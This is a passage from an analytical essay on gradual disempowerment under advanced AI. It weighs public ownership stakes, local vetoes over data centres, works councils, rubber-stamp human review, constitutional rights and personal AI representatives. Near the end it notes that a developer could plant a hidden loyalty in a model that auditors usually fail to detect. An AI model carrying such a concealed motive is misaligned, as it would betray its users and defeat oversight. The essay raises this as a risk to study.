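The best reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people with enforceable claims and votes are owners, not mere recipients. A government can punish critics by leaving them off a benefits list, but a company that declares a dividend must pay it on every share of the same class, and shareholders can sue if it does not. Shareholders can also vote together to replace the directors, whereas people on benefits can replace the officials who pay them only through a general election. The strength of this reply depends on whether courts and legislatures protect the claims and whether people keep their votes, both of which were tested in Alaska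 and Russia.

### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska created its Permanent Fund by constitutional amendment in 1976 to save part of its oil revenue, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the earnings. The state abolished its personal income tax in 1980. Alaskans therefore live in something close to the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe, with a state that gets much of its money from a resource and sends some of it to citizens.

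In 2016, after falling oil prices left a deficit of billions of dollars, Governor Bill Walker vetoed $666 million of the $1.36 billion that the legislature had set aside for dividends. Each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, but the state's supreme court upheld the cut in *Wielechowski v. State* in August 2017. The court ruled that the constitution protected the money in the fund, but that the legislature had to approve the dividends every year like other spending, and the governor could veto them.

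Later governments kept the dividend low in most years. It fell from $2,072 in 2015 to $1,000 in 2025, even though the fund grew from about $53 billion to more than $80 billion. Alaskans owned the fund only through their government, so they had no claim that a court would enforce. A constitutional amendment could have made the dividend a legal right.

Alaskans could still vote, which makes their case less bleak for public funds than it looks. In a 1999 advisory ballot, about 83% of them opposed spending the fund's earnings on government, and no governor has risked abolishing the dividend. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore it in full, although the legislature has not returned to the old formula. Walker also had a defensible reason for the veto, since he wanted to keep the state from running through its savings. Alaska's voters protected part of their income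 because politicians needed their votes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that need.

### Russia's vouchers

Russia gave people claims they could hold and sell themselves. From October 1992, the government distributed about 144 million vouchers, each with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange a voucher for shares in a state company, put it into an investment fund or sell it. By mid-1994, the government had privatised more than 14,000 medium and large companies, and about 40 million Russians owned shares.

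Control was never spread as widely. At most companies, managers and workers chose an option that let them buy 51% of the voting shares on favourable terms, which left outsiders in the minority. Inflation had destroyed people's savings, and many sold their vouchers, which traded for between about $4 and $20. Workers also sold shares to their managers. People who kept their shares could not rely on the law to protect them. In 1994, for example, the Krasnoyarsk aluminium smelter deleted an outside investor's stake of about 20% from its register.

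Tycoons acquired some of Russia's most valuable companies through bank loans to the government, so the vouchers alone did not create the oligarchs. In 1995 the government pledged shares in state companies as security for these loans, then failed to repay them. One bank gained control of the metals producer Norilsk Nickel after lending $170 million against a 38% stake. In 2005 the economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky reported that 22 tycoons controlled about 39% of sales and 42% of employment in the large sample of companies they studied.

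Russia in the 1990s is close to a worst case, and a country with good courts would probably do better. But even where courts are good, people sell their shares, especially when they lose their jobs, and a stake in AI would matter most during mass unemployment. A government could forbid them to sell. If the state holds the shares for them, as in Alaska, nobody can sell too early, but people depend on the legislature for their dividends.

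Alaska has also tried something in between. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by transferring about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations. Each person who enrolled in a regional corporation received 100 voting shares, which the law barred them from selling for twenty years. Congress later extended the ban indefinitely, unless a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. Similar shares in AI companies would give people equal votes that they could not lose by selling their shares in a bad year. The drawback is that they also could not sell the shares to raise money in an emergency.

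### When foreigners own the AI

American politicians can debate taking half the stock of the leading AI companies because several of them are American companies, but most countries will import their AI. Wossnig simulates an automating economy in which households work, save and hold shares, and varies how much of the AI's intellectual property foreigners own. The model separates the ordinary return on robots from the AI rent, which is the extra money the AI's owner can charge because others cannot copy the technology. In the main simulations, this rent is about an eighth of the country's output.

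If the owners live in the country, the rent stays there and the main problem is inequality. Wossnig measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has equal wealth and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of it. Without intervention, the coefficient is about 0.63. Taxes on wealth reduce it to about 0.15, but an income tax that funds a basic income leaves it near 0.63. People can therefore receive money from AI for years without owning much more of the economy.

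If the owners are abroad, the rent leaves the country as a licence fee. In the simulation, foreigners gradually acquire about 70% of the country's capital, and almost all of it if the rent grows as automation spreads. A wealth tax on residents cannot capture the rent, and taxes on corporate profits, robots, computing or tokens mostly fail to. The simulated government can capture it by taxing either the revenue that AI companies earn in the country or the licence fee before it leaves. Wossnig presents these results as comparisons rather than forecasts, dependent on the model's assumptions, such as an economy that always produces as much as it can.

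They seem to contradict Irwin and colleagues, who favour a token tax partly because it would raise money in countries that import AI. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a tax set as a percentage of local customers' bills is close to the revenue tax that works in Wossnig's model. But Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses buy to make something else, so their tax might miss much of the AI that replaces workers.

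A smaller country also has less power to insist on payment. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and they suggest that importing countries act together. Britain's Parliament cannot order an American company to hand over half its stock. Britain could buy shares, but only on a small scale. The Congressional Research Service reports that Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies in 2026. That amount, about $675 million, would have bought 0.04% of Anthropic at the closing price on its first day of trading.

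### What ownership adds to leverage

A stake increases people's leverage only if a powerful actor would lose something by ignoring them. Workers can stop production by striking, but shareholders take nothing out of the company by selling, because it has already spent their money on machines and somebody else buys the shares. Shareholders do have leverage when they can vote out directors, go to court, or refuse to invest when the company needs new money. A yearly payment from a fund therefore adds very little leverage, while equal voting shares that nobody can sell add the most.

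Such shares would help Alder, the imaginary town whose residents understand their water utility but cannot change what it does. If each household had an equal vote, they could replace the directors. Birch's residents, who cannot tell a poisoned reservoir from a faulty gauge, would not know when to replace them. Companies with public shareholders have to publish accounts and warn of risks, which would help Birch's residents a little. But residents who lived on the utility's dividends might come to prefer weaker disclosure rules.

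AI companies will have less reason to share control as they grow richer, because they could then pay for expansion out of profits and spend more on lobbying against laws like Sanders's. For now, they and their suppliers need outside money. The Congressional Research Service cites one investment manager's estimate that additional AI investment worldwide will total about $7.5 trillion from 2026 to 2030. Pension funds and governments that supply part of it could demand voting rights in return, which Anthropic's new shareholders did not get for their $81 billion.

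## Veto points, and rights that do not depend on economic usefulness

People who live on dividends, or whose shares carry few votes, depend on others not to change the terms. A legislature can also give them leverage that they keep even if no one needs their work. It can create veto points, where a person or body can stop a decision, and it can guarantee rights to everyone. Both depend on the law, so they last only while powerful actors have some reason to obey it.

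A veto's force depends on what backs it. A town can withhold land that a company needs. A regulator can refuse a licence because the law gives the office that power and courts will enforce it. A caseworker who has to click "approve" before a decision takes effect can also refuse, but may have no power beyond withholding the click.

### Refusing land and electricity

AI runs in data centres, which need land, water and a great deal of electricity, and local residents often have a legal say over their construction. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's count for the election site Ballotpedia (2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three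 six-month pauses, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed the industry. Nine of the 40 were non-binding. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. In an opinion piece, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) notes that several Ohio bans passed with over 70% of the vote, and that political groups aligned with the AI industry spent millions on the midterm elections but gained little.

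Most of these voters were worried about utility bills, water and pollution, not about losing influence over society. A company that needs a site has to deal with their refusal whatever their reasons are. But people with these worries might accept a data centre if the company paid for its power station and cut their bills. They would then have used their leverage to get lower bills, but not a say in what the AI does.

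A town's leverage over a data centre's owner depends on the owner's alternatives. Suppose a data centre would earn its owner 100 at the best site, 90 at the next best and 40 at the only other one. If the first town refuses, the owner loses 10. If the first two towns both refuse, the owner loses 60. A single ban is therefore mostly a nuisance to the industry, but dozens of bans in the places with the best power supply could be expensive. Better AI could increase this leverage even as it weakens that of workers, because a company that automates more of its work needs fewer people but more computing.

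The veto mostly applies to buildings that do not exist yet. In Trenton, Ohio, the state's Supreme Court ordered the city council to let residents vote, as Bot Mutiny's *Alhambra and Emporia Put Data Center Bans on the November 3 Ballot* (2026) describes. About 80% then voted to ban data centres that need more than 25 megawatts of power. The property company Prologis was already building one that would need 250, and it sued the city on 12 November, according to Giella's *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (2026). Prologis argues that Ohio law protects the project because it has valid permits and the company has spent more than $42 million on it. On the same day, planners in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, approved a data centre under old zoning rules because the developers had applied before the city replaced those rules in October.

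Courts can also weaken a vote before it happens. Bot Mutiny reports that a county court in Kansas ordered the city of Emporia to hold a vote on a ban, but suspended the ban's legal effect whatever the result. Shakur (2026) reports in *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure* that the court kept a proposed restriction in the city of Wilmington off the ballot. In November, Wilmington's voters still defeated four proposals to rezone land for industry. Elsewhere, developers have asked federal courts to overturn local pauses as violations of due process, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*.

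A developer can avoid a local veto by building on land the town does not control. Townsite Solar 2 first wanted to build a data centre on land owned by Boulder City, Nevada. *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (Groetzinger, 2026), written for an advocacy group, says the city voted against this, but *Boulder City Data Center Fight Shifts To Federal Land* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that the company withdrew its request. The company then moved the project to nearby federal land, where it already had permission for a solar farm. In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages the site, amended that permission to allow an 80-acre data centre, without a new environmental review or a public comment period.

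Residents and environmental groups appealed, and on 1 September an appeals board in the Interior Department halted construction, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Halts Public Lands Data Center in Nevada Before Construction Begins* (2026). The board found that the appeal would probably succeed because the agency had not reviewed this particular project. The agency has since asked to withdraw the approval and reconsider it. But it could carry out the missing review and approve the data centre again, whatever the residents want. Groetzinger counts at least 16 more applications for data centres on public land. KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) describes the Boulder City dispute, which was still going on in December, as a possible precedent for them.

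### Officials who can refuse

A veto held by an office can cover far more than one town. Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, paused permits for data centres across the whole state in 2026. Umatilla, a town that relies on data centres and has more than 20 projects running or under development, objected. In October, five of its six councillors voted to declare a state of emergency because of the tax revenue the town could lose, according to Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). Their resolution also authorises the city manager to seek a remedy in court.

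Umatilla is a small example of what Drago and Laine fear for whole countries. A government that gets much of its money from AI companies can keep every legal power to stop them and still not want to use those powers.

The most ambitious proposed vetoes would cover the AI models themselves. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress, none of them law, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's version would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

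That requirement changes what happens if the regulator does nothing. If a company may release a model unless someone blocks it, an understaffed or intimidated regulator lets everything through. If the company must wait for approval, the same regulator holds up every release, which gives the company a reason to want it well staffed, but also a reason to want it lenient. In both cases officials would hold the veto, and the public could influence them only through elections and the courts. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, a few people inside the government use AI to seize power, and the officials who could block the model might be among them.

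### German works councils

German employees can gain a veto over some workplace decisions by electing a works council, which they may do in any workplace with at least five employees. The council shares decisions with the employer about working hours, leave, monitoring and dismissal procedures. About 40% of German workers have a works council, according to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*.

Suppose a warehouse wants to introduce an AI system that records how fast each person works. The employer must first reach an agreement with the council. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The council can therefore delay the system and bargain over it, but cannot block it permanently. The council has less power when an employer wants to replace workers with AI. The employer must consult the council and negotiate compensation, but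 can go ahead with the job cuts.

Since 2021, German law has also made it easier for works councils to get help understanding the software. They could already bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense, but they had to show that they needed one. The law now treats an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI to do its job. The BVAU, an association of company employment lawyers, objected that agreements on workplace technology already take enormous effort to reach, and that experts would add to it. It pointed out that many negotiations end with the employer promising not to use any data on performance or behaviour. Experts do add work, but a council that cannot tell what the software records can hardly judge how much such a promise protects employees.

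It is less clear whether these powers change much. The best evidence concerns another part of the German system, in which workers elect some members of a company's supervisory board. Until 1994, most German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats. A reform then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the rule for older ones. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021, *Labor in the Boardroom*) compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Seats on the board had no effect on wages or on the workers' share of the company's income. But companies with worker directors had 40% to 50% more capital in the long run, which contradicts the common worry that shared control scares investors away.

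Workers who elect a third of a company's board cannot block a decision that the other two-thirds support. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half the board, but the shareholders' side has the tie-breaking vote. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed the wider evidence on boards and works councils in *What Does Codetermination Do?* and found either no effects or small positive ones on workers and companies. Their first explanation is that the laws give workers little authority. They also suggest that countries with such laws already had a lot of informal consultation, and that unions may serve some of the same purposes.

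The studies are weak evidence about vetoes over technology, because a council that keeps a surveillance system out of a warehouse may not change wages. They also cover decades when German companies still needed their workers. But they are a reason not to measure employees' leverage by counting their seats. A government that wanted to increase that leverage would let employees' representatives block a few decisions, rather than give them a permanent minority of votes on every decision.

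### When the veto is only a signature

Many laws require a person to approve an automated system's recommendations. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies for government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people generally cannot do the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to justify using faulty systems.

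The next year, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a computer program to identify claims that did not match its list of accepted tests and treatments, and that company doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the system speeds up payment for routine tests. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the law's requirement of a doctor's judgment did nothing to prevent those refusals.

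Reviewers who take their time can still be misled by wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. All of them could have ignored the suggestions, and they had been trained to read the images without them.

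In three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found no sign of exaggerated respect for machines. People followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The effort of disagreeing may matter more. In a 2025 experiment with 2,784 people, Jacob Beck and colleagues found that participants who had to correct any AI suggestion they marked as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark them. Disagreeing takes extra work in most offices too, since a caseworker who overrules the software usually has to explain why.

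People who use AI agents also tend to stop approving every step as they gain experience. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. That can work for a programmer who sees the results and wants the program to run, but a benefits official who never hears from the people wrongly refused has much less evidence of when to step in.

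Green would instead require an agency, before it uses the system, to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all, show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review. One way to produce that evidence would be to plant errors in a trial. If reviewers approved 90 out of 100 deliberately wrong refusals, the agency could not call their approval a safeguard. It could then give reviewers more time, protect those who overrule the system, or stop automating that decision.

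Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, expects something similar to happen to democracy as a whole. People would still vote and pass budgets, but AI systems would decide which options reached them, and the officials who might object would gradually lose the skill to do so. In Sahoo's simulation, people's ability to contest decisions declines past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Formal ways of contesting decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it. These figures follow from assumptions Sahoo chose, so they are not a forecast. The order of events is plausible, though, and it means a veto can stop being effective long before anyone repeals it.

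### Rights for people whom nobody needs

A constitution can guarantee people a vote, property and an income whether or not they are economically useful, instead of giving them a role in particular decisions. Rich democracies already do some of this. Retired people, for example, keep their votes and savings without having to show that they still contribute.

Germany comes close to a guaranteed income. In 2010 its Constitutional Court ruled that human dignity entitles everyone in need to enough money for a decent minimum existence. In 2019 the court allowed the state to cut the basic payment by 30% for unemployed people who broke benefit rules, for example by turning down a job, but it struck down cuts of 60% or more. Parliament can change how it calculates the minimum, but it cannot abolish the principle by amending the constitution, which forbids amendments that affect human dignity. Alaskans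 had no such constitutional protection when their governor halved the oil dividend.

If the leverage account is right, however, such rights would be secure only while people were still useful, and would fail just when people needed them. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that a group has power if it can coordinate and can either fight or withhold work. People who lose their jobs to AI and face an army of drones can neither fight nor withhold work, so a democracy that still served them would be "a fragile arrangement", surviving mostly through inertia.

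Pensioners have great political influence even though they do little paid work. The same essay offers this as a reason for hope, suggesting that those who hold the jobs and the weapons may keep the system going because they do not want chaos. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old and whose parents are pensioners. If nobody had leverage, no such group would exist to protect the rest.

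### Turning temporary leverage into lasting rights

The best answer to the puzzle comes from *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), in which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why European elites gave poorer people the vote. They start from the fact that crowds can threaten a revolution only occasionally, for instance during a recession or after a lost war.

Suppose an elite receives 30 a year, and everyone else can threaten it only in the first of the next five years. A revolution would leave the elite with nothing. It would bring the people only 60 over the five years, because fighting destroys much of the country's wealth. The elite could offer its whole first-year income to prevent a revolution, but that is only 30. It could promise more later, but everyone knows it will have no reason to pay once the threat has passed. If it extends the vote, the new majority can tax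 it 15 every year. Over the five years, the people get 75 and the elite keeps 75, so both prefer this to a revolution.

The vote works where the promise doesn't because it changes who makes the later decisions. People gain it because their leverage is temporary. If they could threaten revolution every year, the elite would have a reason to pay them 12 every year and could do so without sharing power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany, with Europe's strongest socialist movement, introduced social insurance well before its voters controlled the government. In Britain, by contrast, Earl Grey told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow," when he defended what became the 1832 Reform Act.

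On this theory, workers who expect AI to weaken their position should use their remaining strength to change who makes decisions, rather than to obtain a promise of payments. *Liberty by Design*, a book-length essay on government in an automated society, similarly urges citizens to establish formal checks in place of the informal ones that automation removes, while they can still insist on them. These would include AI tools that help legislatures and courts keep up with an automated executive.

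Elites can also take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson recognise this, and in later work they describe how groups that lose formal power can compensate through lobbying, bribery or force. In Louisiana, about 130,000 Black men were registered to vote in 1896. The state adopted a new constitution with literacy and property tests in 1898, and by 1904 about 1,300 were registered. Throughout this period, the text of the US Constitution forbade racial restrictions on voting, as it had since 1870.

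This case is hard to explain with a simple version of the leverage account, because Louisiana's landowners still needed Black workers. Those workers lacked protection from violence and allies willing to defend them. The federal government had stopped enforcing their rights, and most white voters did not object. Yet the poll taxes and tests that Southern states adopted in these years also kept many poor white men from voting, even though these men had let the rules pass.

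### Why an untouched group might help

The political scientist Barry Weingast analysed this kind of failure in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). A small version of his game shows what a constitutional right needs to last.

Two groups, A and B, hold 8 each. The ruler tries to take 3 from A. Each group can resist or do nothing, and a group that resists loses 1. The ruler fails only if both resist.

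| | B resists | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A has 7, B has 7 | A has 4, B has 8 |
| A does nothing | A has 5, B has 7 | A has 5, B has 8 |

If they play only once, B does not resist, because it keeps 8 instead of 7 whatever A does. A can work this out, and resisting alone would leave it with 4 instead of 5, so A does not resist either. The ruler takes the 3, although the two groups could have prevented this by resisting together.

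B's calculation changes if it expects to be next. Suppose a ruler who succeeds in robbing A may then take 3 from B, while one who fails will not try again. Helping A costs B 1 now and protects 3 later, so B should help if it thinks the chance of being next is above one in three. The ruler can try to buy B off. If the ruler gives B half of what it takes from A, helping costs B 2.5 instead of 1, and B will help only if it thinks the chance is above five in six. A government that paid generous dividends to most citizens while taking the vote from the rest would be using this method.

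Even a group that is willing to help has to know when to do so. A does better by resisting only if it thinks the chance that B will join in is more than one in three. If B cannot tell whether the ruler has broken the rules, A cannot count on B's help. For Weingast, a large part of what a constitution does is set public limits on the ruler, so that each group can see when the ruler breaks them and knows that the other can see it too.

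The wording of a right affects how well people can defend it. Suppose a government uses AI to maintain the electoral register, and the software removes 200,000 people. If the law promises a "fair and accurate" register, half the country may believe the government is correcting errors. If the law instead forbids removing anyone without a hearing before a judge, anyone can ask whether the hearings took place. Leverage here depends on understanding, as the comprehension account would predict, but people need to understand one rule rather than the software.

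Now suppose the ruler acquires automated police and soldiers, and can win even when both groups resist. If both resist, A ends up with 4 and B with 7, compared with 5 and 8 if neither does. Resistance no longer protects B from being next, so B has no reason to help, and A has no reason to resist. This can happen without any change to the constitution, even if both groups know exactly what it says, see that the ruler has violated it and agree that this is wrong.

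Before that point, joint resistance might work some of the time. If B thinks it has an even chance of being next, its expected loss is 1.5, so it will give up 1 to help only if joint resistance succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. If the chance of success falls from 90% to 70%, B still helps and the ruler has good reason to hold back. If it falls to 65%, B stops helping and the right is worthless. A country could therefore automate its security forces for years without any visible loss of rights, and then lose those rights quickly.

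The game has only two groups, and each cares only about what it holds. Real people also defend others out of principle, and some rulers obey the law because they believe in it. Those motives would make rights last longer than they do in the game, but they would be harder to rely on if a few people could act without persuading anyone else.

The answer from the history of the vote therefore works only if people secure both the vote and a lasting way to make joint resistance succeed. A legislature could, for example, require that human soldiers carry out any use of force inside the country, or split control of automated forces so that no single office could command them all. These measures are themselves laws, but they would help preserve people's ability to resist, which defends the other laws.

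### What constitutional rights have done in practice

In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tested whether written rights change how governments behave. They compared the constitutions of 186 countries with measures of how well governments respected six political rights in practice. They expected the effect to differ between rights that people exercise alone, such as free expression, and rights that they exercise through organisations, namely forming unions and political parties.

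Chilton and Versteeg found that countries that put organisational rights in their constitutions respected them more, while writing down individual rights made no detectable difference. They argue that a union or a party has members, money and a strong interest in defending the right that allows it to exist. It can go to court, call people into the streets and tell them when the government has broken the rules. Someone arrested over a newspaper article may have none of this. In terms of Weingast's game, an organisation helps scattered people recognise a violation and gives each of them more reason to expect that the others will act.

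Their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) adds survey experiments and case studies from five countries, including one on trade unions in Tunisia. Tunisia also shows the limits of what organisations can do. Its main union federation helped rescue the country's move to democracy in 2013 and shared a Nobel Peace Prize for it. When President Kais Saied suspended parliament in July 2021, the federation did not clearly oppose him at first. Within a year he had a new constitution that gave him far more power.

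The statistical result has other weaknesses. Countries do not adopt constitutions at random, and a country with strong unions is more likely both to guarantee the right to unionize and to respect that right. Chilton and Versteeg used several methods to reduce this problem, but no method can remove it entirely. Free expression is also harder to measure than whether opposition parties can stand for election.

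A more serious limit is that all the data come from a time when governments and employers needed people. Unions rely mainly on strikes, so a right to form them might protect people much less once employers can do without the strikers. Parties, churches and associations of voters depend less on their members' work, but they too have relied on soldiers and police who might refuse to act against them. The finding is therefore better evidence about how to design a right than about whether that right would survive full automation.

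A legislature could improve on a basic income by setting up an association of everyone who receives the payment, funding it automatically, and giving it the right to see the accounts and to sue if the government reduced the payment unlawfully. Alaska's dividend has more than half a million recipients, but only three people sued when the governor cut it.

### What a powerful actor would lose

Under the leverage account, a veto over a needed resource, such as a site, gives people leverage because a company that is refused loses the difference in value between that site and the next best one. A regulator's veto gives leverage as long as companies obey its orders. Routine sign-off gives none, because a company loses nothing when the person always signs. Rights to vote, own property and receive an income give leverage only if violating them would provoke resistance that could succeed.

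If people instead lose influence because they do not understand what is happening, most vetoes would help very little. Birch's residents already have a switch for their water utility, but they do not know when to use it. A German works council with an AI expert is in a better position, since it can both find out what a system does and delay it. A clearly worded right helps whether people lack understanding or bargaining power, though Alder's residents would gain more from control over something their utility needs, such as the land for its next reservoir.

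Richer AI companies will be able to pay for more lawsuits like the one in Trenton and to seek permission from higher levels of government. Reviewers who approve good recommendations all day will get worse at spotting bad ones. Automating armies and police would do the most damage, because every other legal protection depends on somebody being able to enforce it. Governments can track this by counting how many people would have to obey an order to use force against citizens before it could be carried out, and can treat a falling number as a warning.

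## A personal AI representative for everyone

A law can give people a veto or an equal share in a company, but they still have to know when to use it. A personal AI representative might help people understand their situation and act on it. Ryan Greenblatt, who doubts the value of tools that keep workers productive, thinks good representatives would solve most of the problem.

### Greenblatt's proposal

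*The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* proposes that everyone have a loyal AI that could compete with the AI other people use. The proposal is a sketch that Greenblatt wrote in about an hour and a half. The AI would advise its client and pursue the client's interests on instruction. It would also warn of coming disempowerment, for example when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters of a democracy. It would point out when the client seemed to be making a mistake by their own standards, unless they had asked it not to.

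Greenblatt does not want AI companies to decide whose interests these systems serve, so a law or norm would require the companies to let outsiders customise their models. Other firms could then retrain a model, which changes it more deeply than instructions do, and compete to offer the version most loyal to its users. Inspectors would check that the AI companies had not tampered with this access. A more robust option is for the companies to give copies of their models to secure third parties, which would run the service. Greenblatt compares this to Chromium, the software on which several competing web browsers are built.

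The AI companies could still charge for their models and earn roughly what they do now. A common filter would have to stop people from using the models to make biological weapons, and the companies could not use their terms of service to keep control. A commenter objects that companies could still keep their most advanced models to themselves. Greenblatt's partial answer is to make the companies release models more often.

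### Explaining the world and acting in it

A representative helps its client understand things, such as the terms of a contract or who controls a company. It also invests, bargains and organises for the client to give them leverage. The two functions overlap because people who know what to ask for can sometimes get it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, gave randomly chosen patients at a large Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The experiment covered more than 10,000 visits. Access reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and increased the share with diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. These effects are large given that only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot. Better information gave patients influence mainly with doctors who said they were open to patients' views,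 and the effects were largely absent among doctors who insisted on their own authority.

AI advice on investing also seems to help on average. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that following the advice would bring people's saving and investing closer to the optimum in standard economic models. But Blumberg (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that women and people with less financial knowledge received advice that would leave them with less wealth. A representative also can't invest for people who have no savings.

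Representatives do better in bargaining when their clients take part. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 simulated negotiations between AI agents. When an agent could consult a user, played by another AI model, its side earned 13.7% more on average. Users who only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing.

AI representatives may add the most by helping people organise. A company that earns $100 a year from each of 50,000 customers loses $100 a year if one leaves and $5 million if they all do. Customers rarely leave together, because finding one another and agreeing on a plan takes more effort than $100 is worth. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, suggest that AI agents could find shared grievances and coordinate complaints or departures.

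But companies can often keep such agents out. Many websites ban automated access in their terms of service. In a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a US court is moving towards a rule that an agent needs the website's permission as well as its user's. Pattison and colleagues want a strong presumption that people may delegate to an agent anything they are entitled to do online themselves. Representatives would need both this presumption and Greenblatt's rule, which would open the models but not the websites.

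### Clients with nothing to offer

If the company earned nothing from its 50,000 customers, they could all leave on the same day without hurting it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post asks what a representative could do for a labourer who has no hope of competing with robots, other than organise people to seize data centres.

Greenblatt's answer is that representatives are meant to help people use their power before they lose it. People without jobs may still have votes, for example, and representatives could help millions of them agree on what to demand in return for their support.

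The commenter expects this help to come too late. As long as AI needs skilled direction, companies and ministries with full-time experts will get more out of it than ordinary people. Once AI is good enough that skill no longer matters, it will also have made ordinary people unnecessary. Another commenter replies that the powerful are divided. Rival factions in American politics need allies, and some might defend a system that helps ordinary people.

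That reply is persuasive while elections still decide who governs. It gives people a reason to start early, whereas *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until problems emerge, when people will understand them better and have powerful AI to help. On the leverage account, waiting is risky because a client may have no bargaining power left by the time their representative can explain exactly how they lost it.

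### Stronger representatives on the other side

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that states and corporations would almost certainly get representatives too, and that whoever spent more on computing would get better ones. Someone who sues a large company today already faces better lawyers, but the company relies on human thinking, so a clever opponent can sometimes outsmart it. Kulveit expects a cheap model to lose to a much stronger one running at full power.

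Corporations may also gain more from AI than individuals do. A corporation now divides its thinking among many employees, who lose information and hinder one another. AI systems that all work for the corporation could share all their information. Citizens' representatives would each serve a different person, with different goals, so it would be harder for them to act together.

A small experiment supports part of this argument. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. In two of the four markets, each person's agent was randomly assigned either a strong model or a weaker one. For the same item, the strong model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. Yet the employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a smaller gap in simulated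 consumer markets, where buyers with weak agents paid about 2% more.

The gap will matter less for some jobs. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Inequality* that a cheap agent may be good enough for most everyday tasks if extra capability adds little. Checking a phone bill is probably one of them. The gap will matter more in a lawsuit, where the result depends on which side argues better.

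One of Kulveit's commenters expects representatives with shared values to coordinate much better than human negotiators. Another proposes that the government give every citizen an equally powerful representative, and that all of them debate in a parliament. That system would require a ban on more powerful private AI, which would be far harder to achieve than providing the representatives.

Kulveit thinks AI representatives would help a little, but people would also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. For example, a court rule limiting both sides to twenty pages might help the weaker side more than a slightly better model would.

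### Who controls the representative

A government that ran everyone's AI representative could change whom the representatives serve. One of Greenblatt's commenters imagines a government that requires every representative to put the law first and then rewrites the law. Competing providers are the best protection against this, since people could switch and no single office would control the system. But the providers might all build on the same few models, and a developer could hide a loyalty in a model before anyone customised it. Anthropic's auditors usually failed to find a planted motive, so a provider could not promise that its model had none.

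The hospital experiment shows a milder problem, in which the chatbot served its developer's interests as well as the patients'. It attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' fear of lawsuits. A harmful drug recommendation could cost the developer money, while patients and the health system pay for unnecessary tests. Patients' treatment changed in the same direction as the advice. They may well have benefited, since many doctors overprescribe and there was no sign of worse health in the short term.

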